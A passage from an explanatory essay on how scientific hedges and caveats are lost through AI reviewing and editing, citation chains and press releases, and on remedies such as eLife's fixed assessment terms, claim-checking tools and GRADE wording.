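A further test supports this. The researchers used a program to add hedges to the confident versions, raising the rate from 0.7 to 7.0 hedges per thousand words. Scores fell significantly with all three reviewers (GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini). Removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered scores with all three, perhaps because words like "clearly" read awkwardly alongside words like "appears".

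Many of the added hedges also served no purpose. *Style over Substance?* includes a cautious rewrite of one of its own passages, in which a result the researchers had simply counted "appears to occur" and they "attempt to assess" something they did assess. Human reviewers might object to this too, but none of them read the rewrites. Claude's scores for the original papers were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were, but Claude also had the strongest preference for confident wording of the models tested. A model can therefore agree closely with human reviewers and still be influenced by tone.

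The experiment gives authors little reason to worry about restoring two or three hedges that a model has deleted. Even the milder test used nearly five times as many hedges as the original papers, and nobody has tested small changes. The risk is greater for authors who hedge heavily, out of habit or because their first language has different conventions.

### Why AI reviewers can also reward qualifications

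In the study by Liao and colleagues, AI reviewers gave higher scores to paragraphs with ungrounded qualifications. This seems to contradict a penalty for hedging, but the two experiments changed different things. Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied the tone and told the model not to change the scope of each claim. In the study by Liao and colleagues, the models narrowed the claims or named something that the results did not show.

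The sentence "Statin treatment would appear to have reduced cardiovascular events" expresses doubt without giving a reason. "Statin treatment reduced cardiovascular events, but the trial did not test people under 65" states the result confidently and includes a limit. An AI reviewer looking for unacknowledged limitations would have less to criticise in the second sentence.

The two studies also used different models and gave their reviewers different tasks. Liao and colleagues' reviewers saw a single paragraph, had to assume that its numbers were correct, and followed instructions that favoured narrow claims. In *Style over Substance?*, the reviewers read almost the whole paper and judged its experiments and its contribution to the field. An experiment that varied tone and scope separately, with the same papers and reviewers, would test this explanation.

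If it is, authors who want a high score from an AI reviewer have reason to state their main claims firmly and add plenty of limitations, whatever their evidence. Strong and weak papers would then look more alike.

### Fixed terms for the strength of evidence

Reviewers can avoid these problems by telling readers directly how strong the evidence is. The journal *eLife* publishes a short assessment with each paper it has reviewed. Editors and reviewers describe the strength of the evidence in fixed terms, from "inadequate" and "incomplete" through "solid", "convincing" and "compelling" to "exceptional". Authors can't change the assessment by polishing their paper.

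Reviewers' ratings don't have to be perfect to be useful. In the invented field of 100 claims, the authors' hedging sorted 80% correctly into strong and weak. If a model deleted every hedge, reviewers' ratings that were also 80% accurate would let readers tell strong claims from weak ones as well as before.

An *eLife* assessment usually covers the whole paper, but a paper can have one solid finding and one weak one. Readers also need to know which terms are stronger, and it isn't obvious that "compelling" outranks "convincing". Printing the whole scale beside the rating would solve this. Someone who reads only the abstract in a database may not see the assessment.

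### Checking each claim against its result

Reviewers could also note which result supports each claim in an abstract. PCORI's experience suggests that reviewers find many problems when instructed to look for them, and that authors will usually respond. Some machine-learning venues already have a checklist, but *RIGOURATE* points out that reviewers still have to check by hand whether the evidence supports the claims. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether such checks make published claims more accurate. A journal could run one by giving half its reviewers a claim-by-claim form and comparing the published abstracts with the papers' results.

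*RIGOURATE* is an attempt to automate the check. It takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, finds the relevant evidence in the rest of the paper, and scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). To build it, the researchers used eight models to score 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers, with and without the reviewers' comments. Two human experts rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the scores on new papers.

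That is accurate enough to suggest which claims an editor should check, but not to justify rejecting a paper, and the researchers say a high score should only prompt closer human review. The scores may also depend too much on wording. In one demonstration, the researchers wrote several versions of a claim about how a model represents sentences. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The first deserved its high score because the paper contained no proof. But the second also made a weaker claim, so the demonstration doesn't show whether adding "suggest" to an unsupported claim would by itself lower the score.

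A simpler program could look only for omissions. Keserlioglu and colleagues suggest that editors use their software to find manuscripts that mention no limitations. It would have flagged 45% of the submissions in their sample, and most of these never had any limitations added.

### Comparing drafts and disclosing AI use

Reviewers don't see what a model has changed, so authors are in a better position to check. They could compare their drafts before and after an AI edit and send the journal a list of the claims that now sound stronger or weaker. In *Paper Pilot*'s small experiment, a program did this by counting lost hedges, added promotional words and numbers that weren't in the data. Careful instructions stopped the models from adding superlatives but didn't solve the other problems, so a check is still useful.

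The program measured the net loss of hedges, so it would not flag a revision that deleted "may" from a weak finding and added "possibly" to a strong one. Authors therefore need to compare the claims as well as the number of hedges.

The disclosure statement in *Style over Substance?* is more detailed than many. It lists AI help with the experiments, the code, the literature search and editing "to improve readability and presentation", and says the authors reviewed all of it and take responsibility for it. A reader still can't tell from the statement whether the editing made any claim stronger. Some publishers have required even less detail. By 2025, Springer Nature's policy required authors to report their use of language models but made an exception for copy editing, which can remove a hedge without anyone intending it.

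Reviewers learn little from a bare statement that authors used AI when most authors do, as Holzwarth and colleagues found in biomedicine. Disclosure does not necessarily make people more careful, either. In the experiment by Hazra and colleagues, people who knew which abstracts were AI-generated edited them about as much as the human-written ones. Reviewers could check a more specific disclosure, such as a statement that a model had changed "may reduce" to "reduces" in the abstract.

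## What happens to caveats when papers are cited

A caveat can survive peer review and still disappear when other researchers cite the paper. The statin researchers might write that treatment "may have reduced" heart attacks and strokes in older people with diabetes. A later author with little space to describe the trial could shorten this to "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and people who know the trial only from that later paper won't see the original wording. Researchers dropped caveats from each other's findings long before they had language models, so the question is how much AI adds to the problem.

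### How a conjecture becomes a fact

In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how scientists in a hormone laboratory turned tentative statements into accepted ones. As Kuukkanen explains in *Demystification of early Latour*, they sorted statements into five types. A claim about statins could pass through all of them:

1. A conjecture, often at the end of a paper: "Statins might also protect older people with diabetes."
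2. A claim with a comment on the general state of the evidence: "There is growing evidence that statins protect older people with diabetes."
3. A claim tied to particular evidence: "A recent trial reported that statins protect older people with diabetes."
4. A plain claim with a reference: "Statins protect older people with diabetes [12]."
5. A claim that authors take for granted and no longer support with a reference.

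Latour and Woolgar defined a fact as a statement that has lost its qualifiers and all trace of who made it. Kuukkanen points out that "fact" in this sense means what a scientific community accepts, whether or not it is true. Later authors can rightly drop a "may" if the evidence has improved, for example if five larger trials confirmed the statin result.

Small, Boyack and Klavans (2019), in *Citations and certainty*, think papers are usually cited with less hedging as they age. They searched sentences citing biomedical papers for "may", "could" and "might". For papers cited for their findings rather than their methods, 9.5% of citing sentences contained one of these words in the year the paper was published, compared with 6.9% 20 years later. For papers published in 2000, the share fell from 12.3% to 7.8% over 17 years.

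But scientists may also have been hedging less in general. If biomedical authors cut their hedges as quickly as authors in *Science* did, by about 2.2% a year, that alone would have lowered the hedging rate for the papers from 2000 from 12.3% to about 8.4%. A steady trend wouldn't explain why hedging fell fastest in the first five years after publication, so some of the decline probably reflects growing acceptance. Counting hedges can't show whether new evidence justified that acceptance.

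### A hypothesis about a muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced how a claim came to be stated with more certainty without new evidence. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed this belief and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

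Part of the belief was that beta amyloid builds up early, before other signs of damage. This matters because a cause has to come before its effect. One chain of citation has only two links:

- In 1992, Askanas, Engel and Alvarez examined muscle biopsies and wrote that what they saw "may represent early changes" of the disease.
- In 2006, Murphy and Golde wrote that beta amyloid deposits appear before cavities form in the muscle fibres. They stated this as a fact, and the paper they cited for it was the one from 1992.

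The 2006 sentence omits the "may" and turns a possible interpretation of some biopsies into a statement about the order of events. Readers could spot the change by looking up the 1992 paper, but nothing in the 2006 sentence suggests that they need to.

The original researchers also made the claim sound more certain. In 1998, Askanas, Engel and colleagues wrote that their "previous studies demonstrated" that the abnormalities came first. Two of the three papers they cited had offered this only as a hypothesis, and the third didn't mention it. In a successful grant application, researchers justified their plans by saying that the protein builds up early, and cited two papers for this. One had proposed it as a hypothesis, and the other had called it likely, citing the first.

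Twenty-seven papers stated the early build-up as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of the 37 citations they gave for it were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

Besides hardening the wording of claims, later papers cited the evidence selectively. Four papers, all from one laboratory, had data supporting the main belief, and six had data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. An author could therefore keep every hedge from the supportive papers and still mislead readers by not citing the other six.

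Greenberg studied a single case, chosen for its importance to patients rather than for being typical. Greenberg also does research on the disease and has papers in the network, although a colleague checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers. The study doesn't test whether the belief is true. Even if later experiments confirmed it, the papers cited in 2006 and 1998 had not done so.

### How often citations misreport their sources

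Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers checked about 32,000 citations in medical texts against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong, which usually means the source didn't support the claim at all. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so these figures are a baseline from before authors used ChatGPT.

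These figures include errors unrelated to certainty, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A study by Cobb and colleagues is more relevant to caveats. They checked 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, and about 19% left out crucial nuances or entirely misrepresented the earlier research.

Errors can accumulate if authors copy from each other. Suppose each author in a chain of five relies only on the previous paper, and each has an 8% chance of making a serious error. The chance that at least one makes such an error is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. In practice many authors read the original, which breaks the chain. Baethge and Jergas estimate that only 5.3% of citations are to a paper that took the claim from another source, but authors can also copy a claim from such a paper while citing the original.

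Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, looked for signs of this copying. They matched each of 13 million citing sentences with the most similar result or conclusion in the cited paper, and a trained model scored how closely the two agreed, from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Most scores were around 3.5. They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary, an earlier paper that had cited that claim. The papers with an intermediary scored 0.06 lower. They also tended to score lower when the intermediary had reported the claim less faithfully.

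A drop of 0.06 is tiny, though a small average drop could include a few serious distortions. The score is also a poor measure of certainty. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples of a faithful citation, which scored 4.1, the source reported that playing music and talking to a fetus "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing paper turned this correlation into a possible cause by writing that it "might prevent" autistic traits. The headline experiments by Adams and colleagues suggest that readers may not see much difference between those two phrases, but even if they did, the score would be unlikely to reflect it.

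Citing a study without its setting can do more damage than citing it without its hedges. Chen and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 about opioid use among hospital inpatients, which later authors cited as evidence that opioid prescriptions are safe. By 2017 the letter had over 600 citations, and fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the original context. The resulting impression that addiction was rare played a role in the opioid epidemic.

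### Press releases and the news

Journalists often work from a university's press release, so a news story can be two steps away from the paper. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. A press release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper:

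| Type of exaggeration | Press releases | News stories when the press release exaggerated | News stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims based on correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people based on animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The comparison doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since some findings may be easier to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues also measured exaggeration against each paper, so a press release would count as accurate if it was overconfident but the paper was equally so.

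Exaggerating causal claims did not clearly help press releases get news coverage. Of those that exaggerated, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Caveats were rare, but there was no sign that they discouraged journalists from covering the research.

Universities may have responded to these results. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases about correlational research overstated causation in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after these results received wide publicity. The confidence intervals overlap, and nobody knows whether the publicity caused the difference.

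### AI that reads only the abstract

Researchers now ask chatbots what the literature shows, but paywalls often block models' access to the full papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield asked whether abstracts alone would mislead a model.

Thelwall took about 34,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI, on subjects from agronomy to the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, read each full article and identified its main result. It then rated how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). About 14,000 articles had scores for all three sections.

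In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, they were about equally strong in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. A model that read only the abstracts in the other six journals would miss the section where authors express the most doubt. In some journals, claims were stronger in the conclusion than in the abstract, so a tool with access to the whole paper could still overstate the finding if it relied on the last few paragraphs.

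Thelwall did not test whether AI summaries based on abstracts are more confident than summaries based on full papers. The model was always given the whole article and rated all three sections in one answer, so its ratings may partly reflect an expectation that discussions are cautious. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human judgments because the aim was to find out how a model interprets the text, but other models may interpret it differently. A direct test would ask a model for the main finding, given either the abstract or the full paper, and compare how confident the answers are.

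The problem, if such a test confirmed it, would add to the distortion models introduce when they reword a finding. A model drafting a citation could start from the most confident version of a claim and then strengthen it.

### AI-drafted reviews and citation checkers

No study seems to have measured how often AI-drafted literature reviews drop hedges or caveats from the papers they cite. The closest evidence is Zyskind's experiment, in which models often wrote that an earlier paper had answered a question when the paper differed in important ways.

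Research on AI and citations has focused on references to papers that don't exist. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Are Citations Wrong?* that nearly 300 papers at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 contained at least one invented reference. An editor can find these by checking that each reference exists, but that check won't catch a real paper cited as showing more than it did.

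Liu and colleagues tested whether models can catch the second kind of error. They assembled 1,453 citations with the passages meant to support them. About a third were correct, and researchers had deliberately distorted many of the others. Eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled each citation as correct or as one of nine types of error. All eight did worse on errors of meaning, such as overgeneralisation, than on errors such as a changed number. Letting a model reason before answering improved its score for naming the type of error by 13 points out of 100, but its score for deciding whether there was an error by only 1.4 points. None of the nine types covers only lost hedges, so the results don't show how well models would detect "may" becoming "does".

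*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports better results for a system in which AI agents write and check papers. To test the checking agents, the developers pointed some citations at the wrong papers and widened some claims beyond their evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. The agents caught every planted error in three repetitions, with two false alarms. Both false alarms were about explanations that the paper supported with argument but not measurement, which a careful co-author might also have queried. The developers chose the errors themselves, and accidental errors may be harder to spot.

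Models could also repeat the one-sided citation that Greenberg found. If a research tool favoured highly cited papers, it would answer a question about beta amyloid in muscle with the four supportive papers before the six critical ones. The answer could describe each paper accurately and still give the wrong impression of the evidence.

### What citing authors can do

#### Point to the passage

Authors usually cite a whole paper, so Chen and colleagues had to guess which sentence each citation referred to. A page number or short quotation would make citations easier to check. *Micropublications* proposes a format for citing individual claims, so that readers can trace each one through earlier papers to the original data and methods. Nobody seems to have measured whether either practice makes citations more accurate. Finding the passage takes time, though not much for an author who has just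 read the source. At five minutes each, 50 references would take about four hours. The *Micropublications* format would also require authors or publishers to record the links between claims.

Prieto et al. (2020), in *Data-driven classification of the certainty of scholarly assertions*, suggest storing each claim with its level of certainty. They had 375 biomedical researchers sort statements by how certain they sounded, and found that three levels worked better than two or four. A program trained on statements the team had labelled matched the researchers' classification about 82% of the time. It could label claims with almost no effort from authors, and warn them when a citing sentence sounded a level more certain than its source. But certainty can also shift by less than a level with each citation, so the program would have to compare the sentence with the original paper as well as the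 most recent one in the chain. There is no evidence yet that such labels change how authors write.

#### Repeat the design and scope

"In a trial of 900 people over 65 with diabetes, statins reduced cardiovascular events" is ten words longer than "statins reduce cardiovascular events", but anyone who copies the longer sentence also copies the caveat. Sumner and colleagues found that news stories were more likely to include caveats when the press release had them, which suggests that later writers do pass caveats on. No experiment seems to have tested this for citations. Strict journal word limits make the longer sentences harder to fit, particularly in introductions that mention dozens of studies.

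#### Cite replications and contrary results

Greenberg simulated what would have happened if every paper supporting the beta amyloid claim had also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network, alongside the supportive ones. "Authority" here is a score calculated from links between papers, so the result shows how much selective citation had shaped the network, but not whether researchers would have changed their minds.

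This habit probably takes authors the most work, because they have to look for papers that nobody else cites. None of the review articles in Greenberg's network mentioned the critical data, so reading a recent review would not have helped.

#### Label citations as supporting or disputing

*CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* is a vocabulary for recording citations in a form that computers can read. Labels for support and disagreement could help a reader quickly see whether later papers had confirmed a finding. Labelling by hand adds a small task for every reference, but a program that classified the citing sentences would save authors that work.

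But the totals could be misleading. In Greenberg's network, 636 citations supported the claim and only 21 were critical. A reader who saw those numbers would conclude that the evidence was overwhelming, although most of the support came from papers with no data of their own on the question. Three papers cited a study as confirmation even though it had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients. A program that read only the citing sentences would count all three papers as support. A useful tool would have to separate papers with new data from those that repeat a claim, and also check the cited source. There seems to be no evidence on whether these labels lead authors to cite more accurately.

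### Giving hedges a fixed meaning

A citing author can't tell whether an ordinary "may" reflects weak evidence or politeness. GRADE's wording removes that ambiguity by tying each phrase to a rating of the evidence. An author who changes "may reduce" (low certainty) to "reduces" (high certainty) has raised the stated certainty by two levels, and an editor can call this an error without reassessing the evidence.

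The rating depends on five possible problems with the evidence. Baethge and Jergas went through them for their own estimate of citation errors:

- **Risk of bias:** studies with weaker methods did not find clearly different error rates.
- **Publication bias:** there was no sign that unpublished studies would lower the estimate.
- **Indirectness:** the studies covered many medical fields and types of text, so they bore directly on the question.
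- **Inconsistency:** error rates varied widely between studies, although few studies found that errors were rare.
- **Imprecision:** the confidence interval, from 14.1% to 20.0%, was narrow enough to be useful.

The estimate that about one in six citations contains an error was rated as moderate to high certainty. Because that rating falls between two levels, a later author could report the estimate either with or without "probably".

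GRADE rates a body of evidence, so someone first has to find and assess all the relevant studies, which takes far more work than choosing a verb. Researchers reporting a single statin trial can't do that in their abstract, but anyone citing the trial can look for a systematic review with a rating. They should then name the rating, as in "low-certainty evidence suggests", because readers can't tell GRADE's "may" from an ordinary one.

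Fixed wording would also let authors tell a language model never to change "probably reduces", "may reduce" or the stated rating, which is more definite than telling it to preserve the degree of certainty. A simple program could then check the edited text. No study seems to have tested whether GRADE's wording survives AI editing or citation better than ordinary hedges. The wording might not help every reader, since people in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues barely distinguished a figure that could be "slightly" off from one that could be off by "a lot". Doctors and researchers who know the scale would be better able to use it.
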